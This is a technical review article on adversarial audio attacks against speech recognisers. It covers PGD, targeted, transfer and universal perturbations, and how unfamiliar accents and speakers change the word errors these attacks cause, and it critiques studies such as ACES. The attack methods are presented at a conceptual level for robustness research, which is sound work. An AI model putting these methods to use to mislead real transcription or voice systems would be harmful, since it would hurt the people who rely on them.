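# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition with unseen speakers and unseen accents

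## How speech recognisers are attacked, and what "unseen" means

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text and is used in dictation, captioning, voice assistants and telephone services. Modern ASR systems use neural networks, which, like those that classify images, can be misled by small changes to their input. Adding a faint, carefully computed signal to a recording can make the network transcribe something quite different from what the speaker said, while a human listener still hears the original sentence. Researchers call the added signal a perturbation, the altered recording an adversarial example, and the procedure an adversarial attack.

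Even without an attack, ASR makes more errors on some voices than on others, and it tends to do badly on accents that were scarce in the training recordings. This weakness might compound the vulnerability to attack, since a recogniser that already struggles with an accent may need only a small perturbation to fail altogether. The two might also be unrelated, if an attack strong enough to ruin recognition of one voice ruins it for every voice. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, partly because researchers use "unseen" to mean several different things, and partly because a new accent always comes with new speakers.

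### From audio to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 for each second, that trace the shape of the sound wave. A recogniser must turn these numbers into a much shorter string of letters, and nothing in the recording marks where one letter stops and the next begins. Two recogniser designs appear repeatedly in research on attacks.

One approach is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which labels every short slice of audio. A common example is *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a Facebook AI network trained first on unlabelled audio and then on transcribed speech. The network takes in the raw waveform and produces one frame about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. A Transformer then adjusts each frame based on all the others in the recording, and a final layer gives each frame a probability for every letter.

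People speak far fewer than fifty letters a second, so the frame labels contain many repeats. CTC adds a "blank" symbol and collapses the labels by merging identical neighbours, then deleting the blanks. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, give the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b, which collapses to "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would have merged. Many labellings collapse to the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all those labellings. The probability of each labelling is the product of its frame probabilities. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct phrase's probability. The simplest way to produce a transcript is to take the most probable symbol in each frame and collapse the result.

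The other design is the encoder-decoder. Its best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Whisper works on segments of 30 seconds. It first converts each into a log-Mel spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns this picture into an internal representation, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token's probability depends on the audio x and on the tokens already written:

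P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Whisper's loss, cross-entropy, sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the correct transcript. Whisper predicts each token from the audio and the tokens before it, so during transcription a wrong token early in the sentence becomes part of the input for every later one. CTC doesn't feed chosen letters back into later predictions. Whisper also chooses from more than 50,000 tokens at each step, while wav2vec 2.0 chooses from about thirty symbols.

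The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Insertions can push it above 100%. If someone says two words and the transcript contains five wrong ones, there are two substitutions and three insertions, and the WER is 250%. WER also depends on choices that have little to do with how well the network recognises sounds. Radford and colleagues standardised spelling and punctuation before scoring and saw WER fall by up to half on several datasets. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English with Transfer Learning* (Sullivan, Shibano and Abdul-Mageed, 2022) lowered a network's WER on non-native English from 12.47% to 8.43% without changing the network, by adding a language model (a table of likely word sequences) to help choose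 the transcript. Raw WER figures from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare.

### Computing a perturbation

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. An attacker does the opposite: he leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the audio so that the loss goes up. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a general test for image classifiers. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, apply the same update to speech:

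xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the recording after t steps, starting from the original x₀, and y is the correct transcript. L is the loss, either CTC or cross-entropy depending on the design. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss would rise if each number in the recording rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every number moves by the same small amount α. If a step takes the recording further from the original than the limit ε, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point within that limit. The perturbation δ is the difference between the final recording and the original. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, run 100 such steps.

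The limit ε can take more than one form. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single number in the recording. An L2 limit caps the length of the perturbation as a whole, ‖δ‖, the square root of its summed squares, and the step then usually follows the scaled gradient instead of its sign. Neither tells a reader much about what a listener would notice, so researchers often convert to the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the speech with the perturbation in decibels:

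SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖ / ‖δ‖ )

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude at 20 dB and a hundredth at 40 dB. Olivier and Raj treat 20 dB as roughly the level at which noise does not yet disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible. They warn that both figures are approximate because hearing does not follow these formulas closely.

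Limits on the perturbation's size vary widely. Nafez and colleagues require an SNR of at least 27 dB, which keeps the perturbation to no more than about 1/22 of the speech's amplitude. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, uses an L2 limit of 0.01, which he equates with about 60 dB for a typical five-second utterance, or a thousandth of the amplitude. The first limit allows a perturbation with about 45 times the amplitude, so if one experiment reports greater harm than the other, the size limit is the first explanation to consider, before any difference in voices. Carlini and Wagner use decibels differently. They compare the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording, so their average of −31 dB is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB.

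### Kinds of attack

PGD as written above is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way. A targeted attack tries to make the recogniser output a phrase the attacker chooses. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong phrases for each, and attacked Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly, and every attack succeeded. Each example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card. They had little interest in untargeted attacks because, they argued, turning "sentence" into "sentense" does not help an adversary much.

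Untargeted attacks can do much more than misspell a word. Olivier and Raj describe them as denial of service, since a transcript with most of its words wrong is useless. Untargeted attacks are also better for comparing speakers, because they yield a word error rate (WER) for each speaker, which can worsen by a little or a lot. When a targeted attack succeeds on everybody, as Carlini and Wagner's did, speakers can be compared only by how large a perturbation each one needed.

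Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another whose parameters are unavailable. Whether this works depends heavily on how the two models are related. Olivier and Raj computed PGD perturbations at 25 dB on a CTC model and tested them on a different, encoder-decoder model, whose WER rose from 5.02% on clean speech to only 14.13%. When they used two wav2vec 2.0 models that started from the same pre-trained network, the target's WER rose from 6.27% to 80.01%. Companies commonly fine-tune a public recogniser, meaning that they train it further on their own recordings. Nafez and colleagues study an attacker who has the public model but not the private fine-tuned version.

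The design of the recogniser also matters. Olivier and Raj found that encoder-decoders were harder than CTC models to attack with PGD. They suspect that the greater depth of encoder-decoders makes the gradient less useful to the attacker without making the model any safer, because Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which copes better with such gradients, succeeded on their Transformer encoder-decoder in every case.

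All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording. To make a universal perturbation, the attacker instead fits one signal on a collection of recordings and then adds it, unchanged, to any others. This is the natural choice for attacking live speech, because the attacker does not need to know in advance what the victim will say. But because the signal is not fitted to each new recording, it may not work on speakers who were not in the collection.

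### Three senses of "unseen"

In the ordinary sense, an unseen speaker or accent is one absent from the recogniser's training data, which can often be checked by looking at the datasets. Many versions of wav2vec 2.0 are trained on LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobooks read mostly by native speakers of English. Parekh attacks such a model with accents including Indian, Malaysian and Singaporean English, which its transcribed training data hardly covered. Outsiders cannot make this check for Whisper. OpenAI released the models and the code for running them, but Radford and colleagues describe the training audio only by hours and languages, so a tester cannot tell whether it included a particular person, or anyone from a particular town.

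A voice can also be missing from the data used to train a defence. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack recordings and then train the recogniser on the altered recordings with their correct transcripts. They usually do this with much less data than the recogniser was originally trained on. A person's voice may therefore be well represented in the original training data but missing from the defence's. The recogniser then transcribes that person accurately when there is no attack, but the defence may not work for them as it does for others.

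Finally, a voice can be absent from the recordings on which the attacker fitted the perturbation. This sense applies only to universal perturbations. When PGD computes a new perturbation for each recording, the attack has already "seen" the exact utterance it is used on, so it makes no sense to ask whether it generalises to new speakers. The three kinds of absence can occur in any combination, and a finding about one is little evidence about the others. For example, a universal perturbation fitted on some speakers may also work on new ones, but the recogniser may have been trained on all of those people or on none.

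### A new accent always brings new speakers

Anyone who removes Vietnamese-accented English from a training set removes every Vietnamese-accented speaker along with it. The reverse does not hold: one can remove a single Vietnamese speaker and keep the others. The condition "unseen accent" therefore contains the condition "unseen speaker" and adds something to it, and to find out what the accent itself contributes one has to subtract:

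accent's own effect = harm under unseen accent − harm under unseen speaker

Harm here means the rise in WER that the attack causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack adds 20 points of WER for speakers the model trained on, 26 points for new speakers with familiar accents, and 35 points for new speakers with new accents. The effect of the new accents is 35 − 26 = 9 points. Without the middle condition, an experimenter would compare 35 with 20 and attribute all 15 points to the accent.

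In *Speech Technology for Everyone*, Shibano, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested all three conditions on clean speech, with no attack. They used L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English sentences read by 24 people, four for each of six first languages. They fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 model and always tested it on sentences it had not been trained on. WER was 9.27% when all 24 speakers were in the fine-tuning data, and 9.96% when they held out one speaker of each accent in rotation. When they held out one whole accent at a time, the six results averaged 10.59%. Because of the rotation, every speaker was tested both as an unseen speaker and as a speaker of an unseen accent, as the subtraction requires.

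New speakers worsened WER by about 0.7 points, and new accents by about 0.6 more. Both effects are small and uncertain. In the condition with one speaker held out per accent, WER varied across the four rounds with a standard deviation of 0.64 points, about as large as the effects. The training sets also differed slightly in size, with 18 speakers in one condition and 20 in the other.

The average also hides differences between accents. Vietnamese-accented speech had a WER of 15.14% with its speakers in the fine-tuning data and 18.81% with the accent held out, while the WER for Spanish-accented speech barely changed, from 8.92% to 8.89%. The effect of holding out an accent can be measured fairly only by comparing that accent with itself under another condition, because some accents were already harder for the model. Vietnamese-accented speech had a WER of 18.81% and Hindi-accented speech 6.67%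 when each was held out, but most of that gap existed before any fine-tuning on accented English, when the model scored 23.30% and 6.93%.

Individual speakers also vary a great deal. Sullivan and colleagues, who extended the same work, fine-tuned models on three of the four speakers of a single accent and tested them on the fourth. The standard deviation of WER across held-out speakers was 1.12 points for Hindi and 4.87 for Vietnamese. With only four speakers per accent, differences between individuals can look like an effect of accent. No study seems yet to have held out speakers and accents separately while attacking several defended recognisers, so the evidence has to come from studies that each cover part of the question.

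### When a model learns voices instead of accents

Another reason to use different speakers for training and testing is that a model can learn to recognise individual voices instead of the speech features it is meant to learn. This shows most clearly in programs that name a speaker's accent rather than transcribe the words. In *What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?*, Yang, Shekar and colleagues (2023) trained a wav2vec 2.0 model to sort recordings into seven accents, using 21 speakers for training and 7 others for testing. In their first attempts, the model did very well on its training speakers and very poorly on new ones. They concluded that it was relying on who was speaking. With three training speakers per accent, the model could do well in training by recognising each voice and matching it to an accent.

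To fix this, they randomly shifted the pitch and resonances of most recordings during training and altered the balance of frequencies, which changes who the speaker sounds like but mostly leaves the accent intact. The model then correctly named the seven held-out speakers' accents 75.9% of the time. They give no figure for the earlier version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, have since measured the problem. They trained a small speech model to distinguish the six accents of L2-ARCTIC. Accuracy was 100% with the usual split by recording, where every speaker has recordings in both the training and test sets. With a speaker-disjoint split, where no speaker appears in both sets, it fell to an average of 81.40% over four rounds, with a standard deviation of 3.62 points. Guessing would give about 17%, so the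 model had still learned something about accents. Its accuracy also depended on which speakers were in the test set, ranging from 79.25% to 86.80% across the four rounds.

Accuracy fell further on other collections of recordings. A publicly available classifier that He and Beigi reproduced scored 99.76% within L2-ARCTIC and 44.52% on outside data. Overlapping speakers cannot account for all of that drop, because microphones, speaking styles and accent definitions also differ between collections.

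These are accent classifiers. A speech recogniser has less to gain from memorising voices, because knowing who is speaking does not reveal what they say, which may be why Shibano and colleagues found such a small penalty for new speakers. Tests of attacks and defences need to account for speakers as well as accents. If an experimenter fits a defence on some recordings and tests it on others from the same people, good results across several accents may only show that it has adapted to a couple of dozen voices. Ruling this out requires a speaker-disjoint split, and measuring how the defence handles a new accent requires holding out that whole accent.

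### Counting the harm

Even when a test is well designed, the way its result is expressed can decide who appears to be worse off. Suppose two speakers, Anna and Ben, each say ten words. Without an attack, the recogniser gets one of Anna's words wrong and three of Ben's. Under attack, it gets four of Anna's wrong and six of Ben's.

| Speaker | WER, clean | WER, attacked | Rise in points | Ratio | Above 50%? |
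|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 40% | 30 | 4.0 | No |
| Ben | 30% | 60% | 30 | 2.0 | Yes |

The attack raised WER by 30 percentage points for both speakers, from 10% to 40% for Anna and from 30% to 60% for Ben. Measured as a ratio, the effect on Anna was twice as large, because her errors quadrupled while Ben's doubled. If an attack counts as successful when WER passes 50%, it succeeded only against Ben, who started closer to that threshold. An accent that the recogniser already handles badly will therefore tend to look resilient under a ratio and fragile under a threshold, even though the data are the same.

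The same thing happens with real figures. When Sullivan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Hindi-accented speech only, it got worse at other accents, again without any attack. WER rose by 2.88 points on Vietnamese-accented speech, from 23.30%, and by 2.54 points on Korean-accented speech, from 8.18%. The increase in points was slightly larger for the Vietnamese speakers, but the relative increase was 31% for the Korean speakers and only 12% for the Vietnamese speakers.

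The rise in points is the best default for comparing accents, provided the clean WER is reported with it. Readers can use these two numbers to calculate the ratio and apply any threshold, but they can't recover either number from a success rate alone. The accent gap, which is the highest accent's WER minus the lowest's, is also a difference in points. If Anna and Ben represented two accents, the gap would be 20 points both before and after the attack.

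Comparing increases in percentage points is misleading when an attack is very strong. If the attack drives both speakers' error rates to 100%, Anna's rises by 90 points and Ben's by 70, so Anna seems to have suffered more, even though the recogniser served her better before the attack. The gap between them has closed only because both transcripts are now worthless. We can therefore learn very little about which accent was more vulnerable from an attack that leaves every accent near 100%.

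## The same attack on seven English accents

In *ACES* (Accent Subspaces for Coupling, Explanations, and Stress-Testing), Parekh ran the same untargeted PGD attack, at roughly 60 dB SNR, on English speech in several accents and compared WER before and after. The recogniser was wav2vec2-base-960h, a small version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The attack was weak enough that WER stayed well below 100% for every accent.

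The recordings came from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, some of whom also state their accent. Parekh has reported two rounds of the experiment, one with 200 recordings each of African, Bermudian, Indian, Malaysian and US English, and the other with 100 recordings each of seven accents, including Singaporean English. "Unseen" refers here only to the recogniser's training data.

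### Which accents the recogniser had heard

Parekh's results can be read as a comparison of seen and unseen accents, although he does not sort them that way himself. The US volunteers in Common Voice are, barring coincidence, different people from the LibriSpeech readers, so they come close to the "unseen speaker" condition, with new voices and a familiar accent. The other groups come close to "unseen accent". Because the recogniser trained on none of the speakers in the experiment, the results can't show the effect of a new speaker on the attack, only the additional effect of a new accent.

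All this depends on which accents LibriSpeech contains, and nobody labelled them. In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) built the collection from LibriVox, whose volunteers record audiobooks. They transcribed the recordings with a recogniser trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, ranked the speakers by WER and divided them roughly in the middle. The half with lower WER supplied 460 hours of training audio, with accents that were on average closer to US English. The other half supplied about 500 hours. Wav2vec2-base-960h was trained on both halves, so its training data included many speakers whom the first recogniser transcribed poorly, some probably because of their accents and others because of poor recordings.

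LibriVox's *Accents Table* gives a little more detail. In *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System*, Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2021) took from it 48 readers from the United States and Canada, 26 from the United Kingdom, and one or two from countries such as India and the Philippines. Readers choose whether to add themselves, and LibriVox warns that a reader's location may not match their accent. The list is also short compared with the number of readers in the training data. Panayotov and colleagues limited each reader to 25 minutes in the easier training sets, so those 460 hours alone required at least 1,100 readers.

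Tests of such a recogniser provide better evidence. Cámbara and colleagues used Common Voice to test one trained on 44,500 hours of LibriVox audio. It did best on speakers from the United States, Canada, Ireland, England and New Zealand, and its WER was up to 10 points higher on accents further from American and British English, such as Asian ones. This supports treating US English as familiar and Malaysian and Singaporean English as unfamiliar. A handful of readers may have spoken Indian English.

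Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues (2023), in *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks*, trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of Common Voice speech from Australia, Canada, England, Scotland and the United States. Its WER on new speakers was 13.3% for US English, 21.5% for African, 29.4% for Indian and 32.2% for Malaysian. Parekh's recogniser, wav2vec2-base-960h, scored 14.0%, 19.0%, 34.9% and 30.7% on the same four groups before any attack. The first recogniser had no African, Indian or Malaysian accents in its training data, and the similar error rates suggest that wav2vec2-base-960h was trained on little speech in those accents either.

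Some unseen accents resemble the training accents more than others do. Prabhu and colleagues also left Welsh and Singaporean English out of training. WER was 17.9% on Welsh speech, not far above the 15.7% for speech from England, but 34.7% on Singaporean speech. The accent labels are crude too. *African* covers a continent, and *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) reports that it was difficult to assign each speaker a single accent even with detailed records of their language background.

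### Who lost the most words

The table below shows the effect of plain PGD in the five-accent round, which has twice as many recordings per accent. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Accent | WER, clean | WER, attacked | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 14.0% | 19.0% | 5.0 | 36% |
| African | 19.0% | 26.4% | 7.4 | 39% |
| Bermudian | 25.3% | 38.6% | 13.3 | 53% |
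| Malaysian | 30.7% | 46.3% | 15.6 | 51% |
| Indian | 34.9% | 45.6% | 10.7 | 31% |

The attack raised word error rate (WER) by more percentage points for every other accent than for US English. For the four less familiar accents, WER rose by 11.8 points on average, nearly 7 more than for the US speakers. If the US row shows the effect of new speakers and the other rows show the effect of new accents, the accents account for that difference. In the seven-accent round, WER also rose less for US speech (9.0 points) than for Malaysian speech (18.3 points).

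In relative terms, WER rose by about 46% for both US and Malaysian speakers in the seven-accent round. The absolute rise was twice as large for Malaysian speakers because they had about twice as many errors before the attack. The relative rises vary in the five-accent round, but accent familiarity doesn't explain the order, since WER rose by less for Indian speakers than for US speakers.

"Unseen accents are more vulnerable" can therefore mean two things, and only one has good support here, which is that the attack caused more word errors for speakers of unfamiliar accents. That increase is what matters to someone who depends on dictation, and it looks worse still as a share of the words that were right before the attack. If we take 100 minus the WER as the percentage of words transcribed correctly, ignoring insertions, the attack in the five-accent round spoiled about 6% of the US speakers'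 correct words and about 23% of the Malaysian speakers'.

The equal relative rises in error count against the stronger claim that an unfamiliar accent helps the attacker beyond the trouble it already causes the recogniser. They fit a simpler explanation, that the recogniser only barely gets many words right in an unfamiliar accent. Some of these words fail without any attack and others fail at the slightest disturbance, so clean errors and attack errors grow together.

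How hard an accent is to recognize in clean audio doesn't fully explain the result either. Indian speech had the highest clean WER of the five accents, but its WER rose less under attack than that of Malaysian or Bermudian speech. Several other factors could account for the difference.

### Other differences between the groups

Parekh notes that accent may correlate with recording conditions in Common Voice, which he did not control for. The attack itself could turn such a difference into an apparent effect of accent. He limits the norm of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, to 0.01 for every recording, regardless of its volume or duration. A recording at half the volume therefore gets a perturbation 6 dB louder relative to the speech, and a recording half as long at the same volume gets one about 3 dB louder. If Malaysian volunteers had quieter microphones or shorter sentences than American volunteers,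 they faced a stronger attack. Fixing the SNR instead of the norm would remove this problem.

Some of the averages may also come from very few speakers. Cámbara and colleagues counted the speakers for each accent label in the release of Common Voice they used: 3,747 for the United States, 1,068 for India, 109 for Africa, 46 for Malaysia, 33 for Singapore and 22 for Bermuda. The Bermudian speakers had made only about 200 recordings in total. Later releases may contain more, but the Bermudian average probably covers a few dozen people at most, so a few unusual voices or bad microphones could shift it.

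In the seven-accent round, the attack raised the WER for US speech by 9.0 points, or 46%, which implies a clean WER of roughly 20%. The clean WER for US speech in the five-accent round was 14.0%, with the same recogniser. Changing the sample of US speech thus shifted the clean WER by about as much as the attack raised it in the five-accent round.

All of these results also come from one recogniser. In each round, Parekh used a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Repeating the run with the same seed would not show how much those choices affect the results.

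### Aiming the attack at accent

Most of *ACES* concerns a narrower idea, that the recogniser encodes accent in certain internal directions and fails most easily along those same directions. If so, an attack that pushes a recording along them should cause extra errors and widen the gap between accents. To test this, Parekh first had to find the directions.

At each layer, wav2vec 2.0 represents every frame of a recording as 768 numbers. Parekh averages these over all frames, so each recording becomes a single point in a 768-dimensional space. He then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the speaker's accent from that point. The probe's weights show the directions in which the accents differ, and a small set of these directions spans what he calls the accent subspace.

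He tried layers 2 to 6 with subspaces of 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, and chose layer 3 with 8 dimensions. When he kept only those 8 dimensions, a probe still identified the accent correctly 96.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five accents. Accent was easiest to detect in layers 2 to 4 and harder to detect in deeper layers, which suggests that the early layers represent accent as a property of the sound and the later ones retain less of it.

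The subspace is real, but the data determine it only loosely, which is a reason for caution. When Parekh learned it separately from two random halves of the data, the results differed by a principal angle of about 48 degrees, where 0 would mean that both halves gave the same directions and 90 that the directions had nothing in common.

The other reason is that the 96.3% may partly reflect individual voices rather than accents. Parekh kept training and validation speakers separate only where he had speaker identities, for example from filenames, and the list of recordings he describes gives just the audio file, accent and text. Only a few dozen Bermudian speakers were available, so a probe could score well on that group by learning to recognise the individuals, as He and Beigi's accent classifier seems to have done.

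Once it has the subspace, the attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes the following sum as large as possible while ‖δ‖ stays within 0.01:

L_CTC(x + δ, y) + β · ‖ UUᵀ( h(x + δ) − h(x) ) ‖²

The first term is the usual CTC loss of the attacked recording x + δ against the correct transcript y, which alone would give ordinary PGD. In the second term, h(x) and h(x + δ) are the layer-3 representations of the original and attacked recordings. The matrix U holds the eight accent directions, and UUᵀ keeps only the part of the shift that lies along them. The term is the squared length of that part, so maximising it pushes the representation along accent directions. The weight β, which Parekh sets to 0.5, controls how much this term counts. Parekh's equation puts minus signs on both terms, and he describes the result as something to maximise, which would make the transcript better. The equation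 matches his description of the attack only if the attacker minimises it, which is the same as maximising the sum above.

The second term rewards shifts within the subspace but does not confine them to it, although Parekh calls the attack "subspace-constrained". The average shift along the accent directions was 0.38, and a shift of that size adds only about 0.07 to the sum. Halving the probability of the correct transcript adds 0.69, if the loss is the plain negative logarithm. The first term, which all versions of the attack share, therefore probably has most of the influence on the shift.

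Parekh compares the accent-directed attack with ordinary PGD and with an attack that replaces the accent directions with eight random ones in the same layer. The random directions serve as a control because steering an attack in any direction might change its effect. This control is lenient, since eight directions drawn at random from 768 may well be ones along which real speech hardly varies. He also describes a stricter control, which learns the subspace in the same way after shuffling the accent labels among the recordings. Shuffling keeps the data and the learning procedure but breaks their link with accent, so any advantage of the true subspace over the shuffled one would have to come from accent.

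| WER under attack | Ordinary PGD | Random directions | Accent directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 19.0% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| African | 26.4% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Bermudian | 38.6% | 39.2% | 38.9% |
| Malaysian | 46.3% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| Indian | 45.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Accent gap, five accents (20.9 clean) | 27.3 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| Accent gap, seven accents (21.3 clean) | 29.7 | 30.9 | 31.8 |

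The table gives the gap for random directions in the five-accent round as 26.6 points, correcting the 25.3 reported by Parekh. Parekh's figure is the Indian rate minus the US rate, but Malaysian speech had the highest rate under that attack.

In the seven-accent round, the accent-directed attack widened the gap from 21.3 to 31.8 points, an increase of 10.5. Ordinary PGD, which uses no knowledge of accents, widened it by 8.4 points, and random directions widened it by 9.6, which is 0.9 less than the accent-directed attack. In another run that Parekh reports elsewhere in the paper, the accent-directed attack produced a gap of 28.4 points, smaller than the gap from either PGD or random directions.

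In the five-accent round the order is reversed, and the accent-directed attack widened the gap least. Every version of the attack widened the gap in both rounds, by between 5 and 10.5 points. The differences between the three attacks are small and change sign from one round to the other, so it is hard to attribute any of the widening to the accent directions.

Parekh also compared individual recordings. For each one, he measured how far the attack moved the representation along the chosen directions, which he calls coupling, and compared this with the rise in WER. The correlation was 0.32 for accent directions and 0.15 for random ones, a statistically significant difference. The relationship for accent directions is still weak, with coupling accounting for about 10% of the variation in the rise in WER, against 2% for random directions. The correlation also doesn't show that moving along the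 accent directions causes the errors. Those directions may also carry information about vowels and consonants, and disturbing that information would cause errors whatever the speaker's accent.

### Trying to remove accent information

If accent directions only described accent, a recogniser could do without them. Parekh tested this by weakening them during recognition. Where e is the representation at layer 3, he replaced it with

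e′ = e − α · UUᵀe

and set α to 0.5, which halves the component of e along the accent directions and leaves the rest alone. No retraining is involved. The change failed to narrow the gap. Under attack, the gap went from 25.3 to 26.2 points, and Indian and Malaysian speakers, whose WER was already high, lost more than US speakers did. The increase may be even smaller than it looks, because Parekh elsewhere gives 25.9 points as the gap under the accent-directed attack.

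The test only halved the signal in these directions, so a probe could still name the accent 93.1% of the time afterwards, down from 97.3%. We can therefore conclude little about complete removal, but the experiment does show that weakening these directions has drawbacks. Parekh's explanation is that the directions also help to distinguish speech sounds. A difference in vowel quality, for instance, can mark an accent in one pair of recordings and separate two words in another. He adds that the altered representations may be unlike any that the later layers processed in training.

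Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, examined this kind of overlap with better control over the recordings, but did not test any attacks. They used a speech synthesiser to produce the same 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten speaking styles. The voices varied in gender, age and accent. Keeping the words and conditions the same for every voice removes two of the uncertainties in *ACES*, but the accents are one synthesiser's imitations.

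They tested ten speech models, including a larger wav2vec 2.0. For each, they found the eight directions that best separated the sentences and the eight that best separated the voices, and measured the overlap Λ between the two sets as the average squared cosine of their principal angles. Λ is 0 when the two sets share nothing and 1 when they coincide. They then proved, for an idealised model in which content, voice and style simply add up, that

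average squared disparity ≥ ρ² · d² · Λ / m

The disparity is the difference between two groups of speakers in the average output of a linear probe. A share ρ² of the probe's weight is in the content directions, d is the distance between the groups' average representations, and m is the number of directions, here eight. If content and voice share directions, the output of a probe for content will on average also depend on who is speaking, and this effect grows with the overlap. When Λ is 0, there need not be a disparity. In the ten models, the measured disparity had a correlation of 0.93 with Λ.

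This suggests separating accent from content instead of deleting it. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained a small add-on network with separate outputs for content, voice and style, and penalised overlap between the directions behind these outputs. The overlap fell by 72%, and the gaps in how well the model's representations and outputs work for different groups roughly halved. These gaps are not differences in WER under PGD, so it is still untested whether the separation would also narrow the gap in an attack like Parekh's.

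### A direct comparison

Even for a single undefended recogniser, no study seems to have made this comparison under an attack that causes mistranscription. The closest is *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025), which examines an attack on privacy. In federated learning, users' devices train a shared model on their own recordings and send back only the changes to its parameters. The attacker tries to work out a user's accent from those changes. Fine-tuning the recogniser on accented speech protected speakers with the accents used. The experimenters then tested new speakers with five accents absent from their earlier experiments: Japanese, Italian, German, Polish and Macedonian. The attack identified these accents with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 0.82 and 1.00, so the protection evidently did not extend to new accents. However, a recogniser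 that reveals someone's accent may still transcribe their speech perfectly.

Recordings for a direct comparison already exist. *The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020* (2021) supplied training speech in eight accents and test speech in those eight plus Spanish and Canadian English. Prabhu and colleagues released a split of Common Voice with five accents in training and nine more only in testing. The training and test sets share no speakers or sentences, so the two test groups are new speakers with familiar accents and new speakers with new accents. *ACES* can only approximate these two conditions.

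On clean speech, the difference between those groups is large. With about 100 hours of training audio, Prabhu and colleagues' standard recogniser had a WER of 14.0% on familiar accents and 23.7% on new ones. With about 620 hours, it had 6.0% and 13.5%. In *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks* (2024), HuBERT, which like wav2vec 2.0 is first trained on unlabelled audio, had 3.87% and 9.49% after fine-tuning on the larger set. More training data narrowed the standard recogniser's gap from 9.7 to 7.5 points, but the ratio of its WER on new accents to its WER on familiar ones rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

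Running PGD on this split at a fixed SNR would show whether an attack adds more errors for new accents than for new speakers with familiar accents. The nine held-out accents may be harder for this kind of recogniser even when it has trained on them, but rotating the held-out accent, as Shibano and colleagues did on clean speech, would settle that.

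## Accent robustness and attack robustness compared across models

The *ACES* results all came from one recogniser, and others make far fewer errors on unfamiliar accents. If the same models also held up better under attack, anyone choosing a recogniser for a varied group of speakers could rely on accent scores alone. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) reports enough scores to check this. The benchmark, first posted in 2024, consists of 114 difficult conditions, including background noise, echo, accented speech and adversarial attacks.

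### Models, recordings and measures

Shah and colleagues tested more than twenty speech recognisers on English and seven on Spanish. The English tests covered five sizes of Whisper, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and several CTC models built on wav2vec 2.0 and the similar HuBERT. They also covered Meta's multilingual MMS-1B and two Nvidia models, Canary and Parakeet. Canary is an encoder-decoder like Whisper. Parakeet comes in a CTC version and a transducer version (RNN-T), a design that can transcribe speech as it arrives.

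The accented English data consists of 640 Common Voice recordings that had been rated clean automatically and whose speakers had reported an accent other than US English. About a quarter of the recordings have South Asian accents, and another quarter have British accents. Each model gets a single score for all accents combined, so the results don't show which accents it handled badly.

The benchmark includes two untargeted attacks. One is PGD with an L2 limit, run on each recording separately, and the other is a universal perturbation fitted on a separate set of development recordings. Shah and colleagues ran both at SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB and averaged the results. At 10 dB the perturbation has about a third of the speech's amplitude, which any listener would hear, so the averages are for a much cruder attack than the one in *ACES*. The English test speech came from LibriSpeech and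 from TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks.

They measure harm by WER degradation:

WERD = WER(Xₛ) − WER(X)

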